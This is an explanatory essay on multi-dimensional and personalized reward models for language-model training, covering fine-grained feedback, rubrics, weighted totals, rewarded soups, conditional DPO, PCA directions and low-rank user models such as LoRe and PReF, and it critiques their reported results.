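*Fine-Grained Human Feedback Gives Better Rewards for Language Model Training* (Wu, Hu and colleagues, 2023) describes an early system of this kind, built for a model that answers factual questions from supplied passages. Annotators marked three kinds of error: irrelevant, repetitive or incoherent text; claims that were false or unsupported by the passages; and missing information. For the first two kinds, they also marked where in the answer the error occurred.

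The researchers trained a reward model for each kind. The relevance model gives every sub-sentence (a stretch of text between commas or semicolons) +1 if it detects no error and −1 if it does. The factual model does the same for whole sentences, and the completeness model gives the entire answer one score. The answer's reward is

0.3 × (sum of relevance scores) + 0.5 × (sum of factual scores) + 0.3 × (completeness score)

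minus the usual penalty for drifting from the starting model.

In the paper's illustration, a user asks whether water boils quicker at high altitudes. The model answers that it takes longer, and adds that the reason is the lower boiling temperature there. The first sentence is relevant but false, so it earns 0.3 − 0.5 = −0.2. The second is relevant and true, so it earns 0.8. With 0.3 for completeness, the answer gets 0.9. An ordinary reward model would give only one score at the end (−0.35 in the illustration), which doesn't identify the false sentence. But separate scores don't guarantee sensible weights, since here the true sentence more than makes up for the false one.

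Annotators compared 200 of the resulting answers with those of a model trained by ordinary RLHF. The new answers were more complete in 19.5% of cases and less complete in 9.5%, and they contained fewer errors of the other two kinds. Yet annotators thought them better overall in only 61 cases (30.5%) and worse in 49 (24.5%), a difference that could easily be due to chance.

Wu and colleagues also found that annotators agreed more about each kind of error than about which of two answers was better. Their completeness model predicted 70.9% of comparisons correctly, while a model of overall preference predicted 57.2%. They take this as a sign that judging a long answer as a whole is more ambiguous. It could also mean that annotators recognised the same errors but weighted them differently. In that case, the separate scores preserve information that a pooled preference loses.

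Nvidia's HelpSteer datasets, first released in 2023, use ratings instead of marked errors. Annotators rated each response on five-point scales for helpfulness, correctness, coherence, complexity and verbosity. Complexity and verbosity are not necessarily merits, so a developer might weight complexity positively for a doctoral student and negatively for a primary school pupil.

ArmoRM, published by Haoxiang Wang and colleagues in 2024, scores a response on 19 dimensions taken from several earlier datasets, including HelpSteer. A small additional network takes the prompt as input and sets the weight of each dimension, so correctness can count for more in a question about drugs than in a request for a poem. The weights depend only on the prompt, so two people who ask the same question about ibuprofen get the same weights, even if only one wants the answer to mention doctors.

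Since 2025, developers have increasingly used rubrics, which let the dimensions change from prompt to prompt. A rubric is a list of things a good response should or shouldn't do, each worth some number of points. HealthBench, a set of 5,000 health conversations that OpenAI released in 2025, has more than 48,000 such criteria, which 262 physicians helped write. Each is worth between −10 and 10 points, and an AI judge decides which criteria a response meets. A rubric for the ibuprofen question might give 10 points for warning about bleeding, 5 for suggesting paracetamol and −8 for calling a few days of ibuprofen safe.

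HealthBench uses its lists to test models, while *Rubrics as Rewards* (2025), by Anisha Gunjal and colleagues, used similar lists to train them, with the judge's verdicts as the reward. This extends reinforcement learning to questions that have no single answer a program could check. But whoever writes the rubric still decides that the warning is worth twice as much as the alternative.

AI judges can also find differences that people don't notice. In *SpeechCritic* (Huo, Mehta and colleagues, 2026), 20 Japanese listeners compared pairs of Japanese recordings, each meant to match an English original, on five dimensions. They called 55.1% of these comparisons ties, while Gemini 3.1 Pro, the AI judge that best matched their overall choices, called 19.8% ties. On a measure of agreement that weights "first", "second" and "tie" equally, Gemini's verdicts on the dimensions scored 42.3%, and 48.5%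 after the researchers gave it hints based on acoustic measurements. A typical listener scored 78.8%.

### What a weighted total can pick

Suppose the daughter could get any of three responses:

| Response | Thoroughness | Respect for the mother's choices | Total with weights 0.7 and 0.3 | Total with weights 0.3 and 0.7 | Worst score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Detailed | 0.90 | 0.40 | 0.75 | 0.55 | 0.40 |
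| Deferential | 0.60 | 0.80 | 0.66 | 0.74 | 0.60 |
| Balanced | 0.70 | 0.65 | 0.685 | 0.665 | 0.65 |

The detailed response wins if thoroughness has most of the weight, and the deferential one wins if respect does. The balanced response cannot win under any weights, because it beats the detailed one only if thoroughness gets less than 0.556 of the weight and the deferential one only if thoroughness gets more than 0.6. It is still what economists call Pareto optimal, because neither rival is at least as good on both dimensions and better on one.

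On a graph of respect against thoroughness, the balanced response lies just below the straight line between the other two responses. At a thoroughness of 0.7, the line is at 0.667 for respect, while the balanced response is at 0.65. A point below such a line never has the highest weighted total. If the balanced response scored 0.67 for respect, it could have the highest total, but only when thoroughness has between about 56.5% and 57.4% of the weight.

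A defender of weighted totals could reply that a policy can mix its responses. If it gives the detailed response a third of the time and the deferential one otherwise, its average scores are 0.7 and 0.667, which match or beat the balanced response on both dimensions. But a third of users would still get the response that scores 0.4 for respect.

The example is a problem for linear weighting, but other preference functions avoid it. Ranking responses by their lowest score favors the balanced one, and the lowest score is still a single number. If x is thoroughness and y is respect, the formula 0.25x + 0.75xy also favors the balanced response, giving it 0.516 and the other two 0.510 and 0.495. In that formula, respect adds more to the score when the response is thorough. Ranking by lowest score has a different flaw, because it places a response with 0.65 on both dimensions above one with 0.99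 and 0.64.

All these rules depend on the scale used for each dimension. If annotators marked respect out of 10 instead of 1, the deferential response would then score higher than the detailed one under weights of 0.7 and 0.3. So a developer can't read a weight of 0.7 as "70% of what matters" without knowing what a one-point difference on each dimension means.

Once the developer fixes the weights, the total score is an ordinary preference function, with the same limits as any other. But named dimensions let the developer see why a response got its total and change the weights without collecting new ratings.

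A reward model could also leave a conflict between dimensions unresolved. Drago, Mussi and colleagues (2026), in *On Generalizing Preference-based Reinforcement Learning to Multi-Objective Problems*, consider annotators who may answer that two options are incomparable, as well as that one is better or that they are equally good. Their version of the Bradley–Terry model starts from the differences between the options' hidden scores on each of n dimensions. It gives each possible answer a strength, and the answer's probability is proportional to e raised to that strength:

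- "The first is better" gets half the sum of the differences, and "the second is better" gets minus that amount.
- "Equally good" gets a constant, α.
- "Incomparable" gets γ√n × (standard deviation of the differences) + β, where γ and β are also constants.

When two dimensions conflict, one difference is positive and the other negative, so their standard deviation is large. With α = 1, β = 0 and γ = 1, the predicted chance of "incomparable" is 97% if the first option is ahead by 4 on one dimension and behind by 3 on the other. If it is ahead by 4 on one and by 3 on the other, the predicted chance of "the first is better" is 87%.

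This fits the philosophers' cases of law and music better than a forced choice, but it makes training harder. Drago and colleagues prove that with two or more dimensions, no model that gives the sensible answer in extreme cases has a convex loss (roughly, one shaped like a single bowl). Training can therefore settle on a fit that isn't the best one. The policy also has to produce one response even when the annotator has declined to choose.

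### One model for many weightings

Changing the weights changes what a model writes. Wu and colleagues trained their question-answering model three times, varying only the weight on relevance.

| Weight on relevance | Average length | Sub-sentences judged relevant | Sentences judged factual | Completeness score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 75 | 63.7% | 76.0% | −0.23 |
| 0.3 | 99 | 51.3% | 81.6% | 0.14 |
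| 0.2 | 110 | 42.5% | 86.0% | 0.24 |

A user who wants a direct answer might choose the first model, and one who wants the full background might choose the last. The judgements come from the same reward models that trained the policy, but when the researchers read 30 examples, 24 followed this pattern. But each row required a separate training run, which is impractical if every user may want different weights.

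One solution is to give the policy the weights as an input. During training, the developer varies the weights and rewards the policy according to the ones it receives. Holgado-Sánchez, Vamplew and colleagues (2026), in *Learning the Value Systems of Societies with Preference-based Multi-objective Reinforcement Learning*, tested such a policy in small simulated worlds. In one, 15 firefighters balance professionalism (following best practice) against "proximity" (saving lives above all else). The firefighters are split evenly among five weightings. The algorithm compares their preferences, learns a score for each value, groups firefighters with similar weights, and trains one policy that can act on any group's weights.

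The researchers measured the range of trade-offs a policy offers by the area of score combinations it can match or beat. A policy trained on the true scores covered an area of 40.5. The researchers' policy covered 38.8 using only the weights it had learned for the groups, although fewer than half of the groups' weights led to exactly optimal behaviour.

A simpler method learned the scores from a fixed set of comparisons and then trained the policy. Its scores matched 91.5% of the firefighters' preferences on test data, but its policies covered an area of 0. In the better method, the firefighters kept comparing behaviour that the policy produced during training. A reward model that predicts recorded choices well can therefore still be unreliable for behaviour that nobody has compared yet.

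Rewarded soups, a method Alexandre Ramé and colleagues proposed in 2023, avoids training a separate model for every weighting. The developer copies a starting model once for each dimension and trains each copy on that dimension alone. For a user who wants weights of 0.7 and 0.3 on two dimensions, the developer averages the copies' parameters (the numbers inside the network) in those proportions. This works only if the averaged network still works well, which is plausible when the copies started from the same model and haven't moved far apart. Ramé and colleagues found that the averages often came close to models trained separately for each weighting.

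Averaging did worse in a later comparison using image generators. *Multi-dimensional Preference Alignment by Conditioning Reward Itself* (Jang, Kim and colleagues, 2025) starts from direct preference optimisation (DPO). DPO trains a model on comparisons without a separate reward model, but it still assumes Bradley–Terry scores. If people prefer a picture because it is prettier, even though it matches the prompt less well, DPO makes the model more likely to reproduce both the prettiness and the poorer match.

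The Multi Reward Conditional DPO method labels each pair of pictures with the result on every dimension. When the label is "win on beauty, lose on match", the model learns to favour the prettier picture, and when the label is reversed, it learns to favour the other one. A user can then ask for a win on every dimension, even if few training pairs had such a winner. The five dimensions were the original human choice and the results from four automatic scorers.

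The researchers trained models in several ways and measured how often automatic evaluators preferred their pictures to the starting model's.

| Training method | Average for the four scorers used as dimensions | ImageReward | MPS |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 67.5% | 62.6% | 68.1% |
| DPO, pairs without conflict only | 79.1% | 79.2% | 76.6% |
| DPO, pairs with conflict only | 59.0% | 56.6% | 61.9% |
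| Conditional DPO | 82.3% | 82.9% | 76.7% |
| Conditional DPO, pairs with conflict only | 78.5% | 74.0% | 74.3% |
| Average of separate DPO models | 65.8% | 62.0% | 67.9% |
| Average of separate conditional models | 63.1% | 61.1% | 65.0% |

ImageReward and MPS are the fairer tests, because neither served as a dimension in training. On these, conditional DPO clearly beats ordinary DPO, but it beats DPO trained on conflict-free pairs by only 3.7 and 0.1 points, respectively. Its advantage is largest when every training pair involves a conflict. All the evaluators were programs, so the table gives only indirect evidence about what people would prefer.

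The separate conditional models did reasonably well before averaging. For example, the one trained on aesthetic quality had an average win rate of 75.4% across all six evaluators. The averaged model's rate was 63.1%, and only 32.3% of its pictures matched the prompt better than the starting model's. This is one experiment with one kind of model, but it shows that a developer can't assume averaging will work.

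Users of the conditional model can also ask for one dimension at a time. Asking only for aesthetic quality raised the win rate on that dimension to 95.8%, while the win rate for matching the prompt fell to 49.3%. Asking only for a better match gave 76.5% for aesthetic quality and 59.0% for the match. Asking for a win on HPSv2, a scorer of overall quality, also gave 59.0% for the match, so the controls overlap in their effects.

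### Whether the dimensions are the right ones

In all these systems, researchers or developers chose the dimensions. Their choice limits what users can ask for, because a consideration that isn't on the list has no weight to adjust. For example, a user can't ask for a religious reply by changing the weights on correctness, coherence and verbosity. Wu and colleagues acknowledge that finding suitable kinds of feedback for each new task takes considerable manual work.

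A developer can test a list of dimensions by checking whether people's ratings on them account for their overall preferences. Huo and colleagues did this by having three listeners judge each pair of recordings on the speaker's voice, emotion, timing, pronunciation and audio faults, and also choose an overall winner. The researchers added up the votes on the five dimensions with equal weights and used the total to predict the overall winner. The prediction was right for 93.0% of the comparisons they had held back when fitting the prediction rule, out of 315 in all.

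This is strong evidence that the list leaves out little that these listeners cared about. It is weaker evidence that each dimension contributes something separate, because the same people gave both the overall preferences and the dimension scores. A listener who already prefers one recording may also score it higher on emotion and timing. The result also doesn't show that equal weights are right when the dimensions conflict. If the preferred recording usually scores higher on several dimensions, almost any positive weights will predict the preference.

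The task was also unusually well defined, because listeners had an English original to compare the recordings with. Even so, they often disagreed about the overall winner. On a separate test set, a randomly chosen listener agreed with the majority of her three-person panel 85.8% of the time. Tossing coins would have produced 75% agreement, because each listener's own vote counts toward the majority. A list of dimensions that works this well for dubbed speech may leave out much more when people discuss abortion or grief.

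Dimensions also need to be distinct. Annotators' ratings of correctness are often almost the same as their ratings of overall quality, so a total that includes both partly counts correctness twice. The developer may believe she has given correctness a weight of 0.3 when its effective weight is closer to 0.6.

Other dimensions measure different things but are hard to improve together. In Wu and colleagues' experiment, relevance and completeness conflicted because background information makes an answer more complete but less direct. When the researchers removed the relevance reward, the average answer length rose from about 102 to 179, and the model copied large parts of the passages. When they removed the factual reward, the model answered more directly but invented more of the content. These results don't justify dropping a dimension, but they show that the weights affect which faults the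 answers have as well as which strengths.

A third kind of dependence is a problem for the additive formula itself. A complete list of false claims isn't better for being complete, but completeness still raises its weighted total. When collecting the feedback, Wu and colleagues partly avoided this problem by telling annotators not to check irrelevant passages for factual errors. A developer could also add an interaction term to the formula, but would then have to estimate more weights.

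### Whether people agree about each dimension

Two annotators may give respect for the mother's choices the same weight and still disagree about which response is respectful. One may think that urging the mother to see a doctor is disrespectful, while the other may think that she can't make her own choice without hearing the medical advice. Different weights can't represent this disagreement, because it is about the scores.

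*Learning the Value Systems of Societies from Preferences* (Holgado-Sánchez, Billhardt and colleagues, 2025) formally separates the two kinds of disagreement. A value's grounding is the ranking of options by that value alone, and a person's value system is how she weighs the values against each other. In the model, a society shares one grounding for each value but contains several groups that weigh the values differently.

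They applied this to the choices of 388 Swiss rail travellers, who each chose between two routes nine times. They assumed that three values mattered: saving time, saving money and comfort. With one set of weights for everyone, the model matched 80.7% of the choices. With three groups, it matched 84.5%, or about one more matched choice for every three travellers. Some of this gain would appear even if the groups were meaningless, because the algorithm puts each traveller in the group that best fits their choices.

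The groups do seem to reflect real differences, though. About 262 travellers mainly valued comfort, 88 mainly valued time and 38 mainly valued money. The algorithm had no data on why anyone was travelling, but business travellers made up 23% of the group that valued time and only 9% of the whole sample. Shoppers were twice as common in the group that valued money as in the whole sample.

The learned groundings matched the data on each value perfectly, but this is not evidence that the travellers agreed about them. The researchers defined the more comfortable route as the one with both fewer changes and a shorter wait between trains, and generated the data from that definition, not from anything the travellers said about comfort.

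The researchers' definition of comfort gave no answer in 28% of cases, so the model could rank those routes in any order. When everyone shared one set of weights, the model gave comfort a weight of 0.99. The researchers suspect that it had fitted its rankings in those cases to the travellers' choices. If so, the "comfort" dimension partly measured whatever made people choose a route, and its weight is not a reliable measure of how much they care about comfort.

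In their 2026 study, Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues use judgements on each value as well as overall preferences, which could in principle reveal whether people agree about what the values mean. But they assume that a society nearly agrees on these meanings, and cite medicine as an example. Their simulated agents all used the same true scores for each value, so the experiments couldn't test this assumption.

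The results do show how hard it would be to test whether people agree about a dimension such as comfort. In a second simulated world, 28 agents control a car and weigh safety, comfort and reaching the destination. The learned comfort scores matched the agents' comparisons only 74.8% of the time. The agents were designed to agree about comfort, so the mismatches in the other 25.2% must come from imperfect learning. A developer who saw the same figure for real people wouldn't know whether the people disagreed about comfort or the model had learned it badly.

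She could find out by having several people judge the same pair on the same dimension. Wu and colleagues did this for 300 answers, with two annotators for each. The annotators rarely marked exactly the same words, but they agreed reasonably well on whether a given sentence contained a factual error. They could check the sentence against supplied passages, whereas people judging respect would have no such passage to consult.

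Where people disagree about a dimension, its score has the same problems as an overall score fitted to their pooled choices. Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues suggest that later work could learn a separate grounding for each person. Every user would then have to judge responses on every dimension, as well as say which responses they prefer.

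## Finding the dimensions in people's choices

Detailed ratings are expensive to collect, and a developer's list of dimensions may leave out what people care about most. Some researchers therefore try to infer the dimensions from ordinary pairwise comparisons. They look for a few hidden features of responses that could explain why people choose differently.

### Personal weights and shared features

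Most of these models use the same formula. Person i's score for response y is

rᵢ(y) = wᵢ₁f₁(y) + wᵢ₂f₂(y) + … + wᵢₙfₙ(y)

The features f₁ to fₙ describe the response and are the same for everyone, while the weights describe the person. A weighted total of named dimensions has the same form, but here training finds the features, and nobody decides in advance what they mean. The chance that a person prefers one response to another depends on the difference between the two scores calculated with her weights, as in the Bradley–Terry model.

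Suppose response A has 2 of the first feature and 1 of the second, while response B has 1 and 3. Ana and Ben weight the features differently:

| Person | Weights | Score for A | Score for B | Chance of choosing A |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 0.8 and 0.2 | 1.8 | 1.4 | 60% |
| Ben | 0.3 and 0.7 | 1.3 | 2.4 | 25% |

If Ana and Ben make equally many comparisons, A wins about 42% of them, and a pooled reward model ranks B first for both people. The personal scores rank A first for Ana and B first for Ben. Each still has their own preference function, but the two functions use the same features.

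Bose, Xiong and colleagues (2025), in *LoRe*, use this sharing to reduce the data needed. LoRe is short for low-rank reward modelling, and "low-rank" means that a few features account for everyone's scores. They first fit the features and weights together, using comparisons from many people, labelled by who made each one. They average the loss over each person's comparisons before summing across people, so someone who made 100 comparisons counts no more than someone who made ten. For a new user, they keep the features fixed and estimate only the weights. In their experiments, each feature has 4,096 parameters, but a new user adds only one weight per feature, so a few comparisons may be enough.

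The people in the training data have to differ in how they weight the features, though. Park, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *RLHF from Heterogeneous Feedback via Personalization and Preference Aggregation*, prove guarantees for models of this kind assuming that people's weights vary in every direction. If everyone in the training data weighted the two features four to one, as Ana does, a model could learn only the combination 0.8f₁ + 0.2f₂ from their comparisons, and no positive weight on that combination would rank B first for Ben.

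### Decomposed Reward Models

Large preference datasets rarely record who made each choice. Luo, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Diverse Human Preference Learning through Principal Component Analysis*, designed Decomposed Reward Models to find features in such data. The method has five steps:

1. A language model turns each response, together with its prompt, into an embedding, which is a long list of numbers (2,048 or 4,096 of them, depending on the model).
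2. The researchers subtract the rejected response's embedding from the chosen one's. Their dataset had about 550,000 pairs.
3. They apply principal component analysis (PCA) to the differences. PCA finds the direction in which the differences vary most, then the direction of greatest remaining variation at right angles to it, and so on.
4. They treat each direction as a reward. To score a response, they multiply each number in its embedding by the matching number in the direction, and add up the results.
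5. They take a few comparisons from a new user and give more weight to the directions that predict them better.

Suppose an embedding had only two numbers, one for length and one for formality, and four comparisons gave differences of (2, 0), (−2, 0), (0, 1) and (0, −1). The average squared difference is 2 for length and 0.5 for formality, so PCA's first component is length.

In the last step, each direction gets a weight proportional to e^(−loss), where the loss is its average Bradley–Terry loss on the new user's comparisons. e^(−loss) is the geometric mean of the probabilities that the direction assigned to the user's choices. If one direction assigned each of five choices a probability of 80% and another assigned each of them 40%, their weights would be two thirds and one third. A developer has to consider both ends of each direction, because the weights are never negative and PCA doesn't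 determine which end people prefer.

Luo and colleagues argue that fitting a reward model is approximately the same problem as finding these directions, but their derivation has a gap. They centre the differences on zero and use a constant without giving its value. The constant is −1/4, which makes a reward of zero for every response the only solution to their equation. The case for PCA therefore depends on how well it works in practice.

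The researchers tested the method on two benchmarks. Reasonable Preference Reversal (RPR) contains comparisons that depend on a stated criterion, such as humour or scientific rigour, and RewardBench is a general test of reward models. They treated each category of questions as a new user and gave the method five examples per category from RPR and 15 from RewardBench. The table shows the method's accuracy using embeddings from two existing reward models, Gemma-2B and Llama3-8B.

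| Rewards used | RPR, Gemma | RPR, Llama | RewardBench, Gemma | RewardBench, Llama |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One trained reward | 71.4% | 84.4% | 73.3% | 87.1% |
| Several trained rewards | 72.1% | 83.2% | 74.0% | 87.3% |
| 100 random directions (better of two kinds) | 84.8% | 87.5% | 78.7% | 86.8% |
| 100 PCA directions | 90.0% | 93.1% | 81.4% | 88.5% |

PCA scored highest in every column, but the random directions did surprisingly well. With Gemma on RPR, random directions beat the single trained reward by 13.4 points, and PCA beat it by 18.6. Much of PCA's gain therefore came from having five examples of what the "user" wanted, which the single reward did not have. With Llama on RPR, the gains were 3.1 and 8.7 points, so the choice of directions accounted for a larger share of PCA's gain.

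The method also worked with embeddings from an ordinary chat model, Gemma-2-9b-it, with which accuracy on RPR rose from 74.6% for one trained reward to 79.6%. That is a relative gain of about 7%. (The paper's text gives 26%, but this matches the gain over random directions.)

The new users in these tests were categories such as humour, not people. A category applies one standard to every question, whereas a person may want jokes in a birthday message and none in an answer about warfarin. Five examples could therefore reveal more about a user's preferences in these tests than they would with people.

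The directions may not reflect disagreement between people either. In the example with length and formality, the longer response won one comparison and the shorter one won another. Two people with opposite tastes could have produced those choices, but so could one person who wants long answers to some questions and short answers to others. PCA returns the same directions in both cases.

### What the other designs assume

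Models that do record who made each choice differ mainly in how they allow people to vary.

Cluster models assume that there are a few types of people, each with its own reward function. Chakraborty and colleagues, who trained a policy for the worst-off group, used expectation–maximisation to find their groups. This algorithm starts with a guess about each type's reward function. It then matches people to the types that best predict their choices, refits each function to its members' choices, and repeats both steps until little changes. A common version gives each person a probability of belonging to each type. Suppose two types are equally common, and each of a new user's choices has a 60% chance under one type and a 40% chance under the other. The probability that she belongs to the better-fitting type is 77% after three such choices and 98% after ten.

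Everyone in a cluster gets the same function, so a cluster model will be wrong about people who fall between clusters. Park and colleagues recommend clustering when there is too little data to estimate a reward function for each person. Pooling people's data introduces some bias, but each function is then estimated from more comparisons.

Low-rank models let people fall anywhere between types. LoRe requires each person's weights to be non-negative and add up to 1, so it represents everyone as a mixture of the same basic rewards. *Language Model Personalization via Reward Factorization* (Shenfeld, Faltings and colleagues, 2025) presents PReF, which also allows negative weights, so a user can dislike a feature. *Capturing Individual Human Preferences with Reward Features* (2025) also uses a low-rank model.

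A linear score assumes that more of a feature is always better for a given person, or always worse. Ideal-point models assume instead that each person has an ideal combination of features and prefers responses closer to it. If x is a response's length in hundreds of words and someone's ideal is 3, her score could be −(x − 3)². She would prefer 250 words to 500, and 300 to either. Daiwei Chen and colleagues used this idea in PAL, a method they proposed in 2024.

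The difference from a linear model is smaller than it looks. For an ideal point z,

−(x − z)² = −x² + 2zx − z²

The last term is the same for every response, so it doesn't affect any comparison. The other terms form a linear score with two features, x² and x, weighted by −1 and 2z. A linear model can therefore represent ideal points if it learns the squared length as an extra feature.

VPL, which Sriyash Poddar and colleagues proposed in the same year, makes fewer assumptions about the form of the score. One network turns a user's past comparisons into a short list of numbers, known as a latent variable. A second network uses those numbers to score a response. Neither network has to be refitted for a new user, but both must already have been trained on other people's choices to interpret hers.

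A mixture of experts combines several small networks, called experts. In *PrefMoE*, Yuan, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained four experts on crowdsourced comparisons of simulated robots' movements. Another network takes a movement as input and sets how much each expert contributes to its score. Policies trained with these scores did better on average than the alternatives in all three groups of tasks, though not in every task.

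PrefMoE sets the weights from the movement and has no information about the annotator. If two people disagree about a pair of movements, the model still gives each movement the same score for both people. It may fit inconsistent data better than a simpler network, but it remains a single preference function and cannot adapt to a new user, however many comparisons she makes.

### Results with simulated and real users

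Bose and colleagues compared LoRe with a pooled reward model, VPL and PAL. The table gives each method's accuracy on new users' choices.

| Users | Comparisons per new user | Pooled | VPL | PAL | LoRe |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simulated, very diverse | 9 | 86.4% | 86.5% | 86.5% | 93.3% |
| Simulated, nearly uniform | 9 | 93.1% | 92.8% | 91.8% | 96.1% |
| Real, Reddit summaries, smaller training set | 50 | 60.0% | 62.1% | 64.9% | 66.2% |
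| Real, Reddit summaries, larger training set | 50 | 64.3% | 62.7% | 63.8% | 66.7% |
| Real, PRISM | About 4 | 61.0% | 58.2% | 59.0% | 71.0% |

The simulated users come from PersonalLLM, a dataset in which ten existing reward models score eight responses to each prompt. Each user is a set of weights on those ten scores. In the very diverse setting, nearly all of a user's weight falls on one reward model. These users follow LoRe's formula exactly, which real people may not. They also compare only their highest- and lowest-scoring responses, which are easier to tell apart than most pairs.

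Even on simulated users, the ranking of methods may not be stable. A later paper, *Uncertainty-Aware Variational Reward Factorization via Probabilistic Preference Bases for LLM Personalization* (2026), compares methods again on PersonalLLM. For new users in the very diverse setting, the pooled model scored 90.5%, ahead of PAL (89.3%), LoRe (88.6%), VPL (86.9%) and PReF (81.1%). Only the paper's own method did better, at 95.1%. LoRe therefore trailed the pooled model by about two points, after leading it by seven in the earlier paper. The set-ups can't have been identical, though, because the reference model in both papers scored about 77% overall in one and 59% in the other.

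The real users in the Reddit test were 40 paid annotators who had compared summaries of posts. Bose and colleagues used 20 of them to learn the features and treated the other 20 as new users. LoRe beat the pooled model by 6.2 points when each of the first 20 supplied 100 comparisons, but by only 2.4 points when each supplied 150. The extra data raised the pooled model's accuracy by 4.3 points and LoRe's by 0.5. Each annotator had made about 4,000 comparisons, half of them available for training, and it is unknown whether LoRe would keep its lead if the models were trained on far more of them.

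PRISM gives the strongest result for real people, a gain of ten points from about four comparisons per user. Its international participants probably differed more from one another than the Reddit annotators did. But the pooled model again had little training data, since 643 people with fewer than four comparisons each supply only about 2,500. Four comparisons also helped much more here than 50 did on Reddit, which is odd. A replication with a larger training set would make the result more convincing.

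Predicting choices between existing responses is also easier to test than writing better ones. As Bose and colleagues point out, the people in an old dataset aren't available to judge new responses, so researchers often use language models as substitutes.

Shenfeld and colleagues did this in most of their experiments. They had a language model play 84 users, each with two traits, such as preferring short or formal answers. PReF needed only five answers from a new user to beat a pooled reward model. They also compared it with VPL and PAL after different numbers of answers:

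| Method | 5 answers | 10 answers | 20 answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| PReF | 77% | 83% | 85% |
| VPL | 78% | 80% | 80% |
| PAL | 56% | 59% | 61% |

The paper's text describes these figures as measuring how well the scores separate preferred from rejected responses, but the table's caption calls them win rates. VPL learned quickly and then stopped improving. Shenfeld and colleagues conclude that a network given a user's answers as context has trouble using a large number of them. PReF instead refits the user's weights after each answer.

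PReF also chooses its questions by finding the combination of features whose weight is least certain and generating two responses that differ in that combination. Once a user's preference for short answers is clear, for example, the next question might compare two short answers that differ in formality. Predictions were as good with 15 questions chosen this way as with more than 40 random ones.

In a small study with real people, Shenfeld and colleagues asked 28 volunteers to make 30 comparisons each, and used the first 15 to estimate each volunteer's weights. In the other 15, the volunteers chose between a response from GPT-4o, then OpenAI's standard chat model, and a version that PReF had adapted to them. They chose the adapted version 67% of the time, with a 95% interval of 57% to 77%.

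PReF improved on GPT-4o's answers, even though it had learned its features from simulated users. But the study didn't compare PReF with a pooled reward model. If most volunteers liked more detailed answers, for example, making every response more detailed could have won many of the same comparisons. Showing each volunteer a response adapted to someone else would have separated the effect of personalization from the effect of shared preferences.

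### Which parts of the model the data can identify

A developer may want to know what the features are, as well as what people will choose. Shenfeld and colleagues note that the data cannot settle this, because different features with different weights can produce identical scores. Suppose a developer replaces Ana and Ben's two features with their sum and their difference:

| | Original features | Sum and difference |
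|---|---|---|
| Response A | 2 and 1 | 3 and 1 |
| Response B | 1 and 3 | 4 and −2 |
| Ana's weights | 0.8 and 0.2 | 0.5 and 0.3 |
| Ben's weights | 0.3 and 0.7 | 0.5 and −0.2 |

Ana's score for A is still 1.8, since 0.5 × 3 + 0.3 × 1 = 1.8, and the other three scores don't change either, so every comparison has the same probability as before. Yet with the original features, Ben likes both and cares more about the second, while with the new ones, he agrees with Ana about the sum and has the opposite taste in the difference. More comparisons would not help to decide between these descriptions, because enough of them would reveal the gap between Ana's or Ben's scores for any two responses, but not how those scores divide into weights and features.

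The new features are the old axes rotated by 45 degrees, with one flipped and both rescaled. Any other rotation would predict the choices equally well, as long as the weights rotated with the features.

Extra rules narrow the possible sets of dimensions but don't establish which set is correct. LoRe doesn't allow Ben's weight of −0.2, but a developer could still replace the original features with 0.9f₁ + 0.1f₂ and 0.2f₁ + 0.8f₂. Ana's weights would then be 6/7 and 1/7, Ben's would be 1/7 and 6/7, and their scores would again stay the same. PReF penalises large weights, which fixes the scale but not the rotation. PCA usually gives one set of directions, but they depend on how much the differences vary in one dataset. Adding more pairs that differ in length could change the directions even if nobody's preferences had changed.

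Letting people call two options incomparable, as well as choose between them, might help find the dimensions behind their choices. Drago and colleagues worked out how much their model can learn from one person's answers of this kind. They assume that each hidden score is a weighted sum of known features and that the comparisons are varied enough. With ten features, for example, the pairs must differ in at least 55 distinct ways.

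They prove that the data identify an option's total score across all dimensions. With two dimensions, the data also identify the separate scores, except for which dimension is which and how large the gap between them is. With three or more, infinitely many sets of scores fit the answers equally well.

The reason is that the probabilities in their model depend only on the sum and the standard deviation of the differences between two options. Suppose one option is ahead by 3 on the first of three dimensions and level on the other two. Replacing every score with twice that option's average score minus the original score changes the differences from (3, 0, 0) to (−1, 2, 2). Both lists add up to 3 and have a standard deviation of about 1.41, so the annotator gives each possible answer with the same probability as before, even though the option is now behind on the first dimension and ahead on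 the other two.

This matters if users choose the weights. A policy trained for equal weights is unaffected, because it depends only on the total. But if a user puts all the weight on one of three learned dimensions, she may get a policy even though another would do better on all three true dimensions. Drago and colleagues' bound means that no other policy can beat hers on every true dimension by more than a quarter of the range of the dimension that varies most.

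### Whether a component is a value or a social group

A developer who could rule out rotations still would not know why people respond to a feature. Wu and Bodhwani warn that a component can predict comparisons well without corresponding to a stable value, a community or a social group.

If long responses score highly on a learned feature, for example, one person may give that feature a large weight because she wants to see the evidence, another because he takes length as a sign of effort, and a third because she had more time to read on the day of the study. A cluster model could group all three together, although they share no value and may have no social background in common.

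Luo and colleagues tried to interpret their top 100 directions by checking which one best predicted the choices in each benchmark category. With Gemma, one direction reached 96.4% on humour, compared with 69.0% for the single trained reward. They picked the best direction using the test questions, which inflates the result. But on 80 questions, the best of 100 random guessers would be expected to get about 64% right. Luck can't explain 96.4%, so the direction has something to do with humour. The same direction was also joint best for user-friendliness, and another was best for both storytelling and linguistic creativity, so the directions don't correspond one to one with named qualities.

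A language model can also name the components. Shenfeld and colleagues gave GPT-4 the responses that scored highest and lowest on each component and asked for a label. Some labels, such as "Informal vs. Formal", closely matched the traits the researchers had given their simulated users. This comparison is a useful check, but it isn't possible with real people, whose traits aren't known in advance, and a capable language model can probably find a plausible label for almost any two sets of texts.

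Wu and Bodhwani suggest several tests to run before treating a component as a group of people. The component should reappear when researchers resample the data, predict answers to new questions, and add predictive power beyond simple descriptors or a few of a person's earlier answers. If researchers interpret the component as a particular value, they should check that interpretation with people. When testing stability, a developer should compare the predictions of two training runs before concluding that the runs disagree, since they may find the same space of features with different axes.

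The available datasets limit such tests. Shenfeld and colleagues report that most of them don't have several people judging the same pair of responses, which is why they relied so much on simulated users and had to add artificial judgements to PRISM. Community Alignment is better suited because it has repeated judgements of the same prompts.

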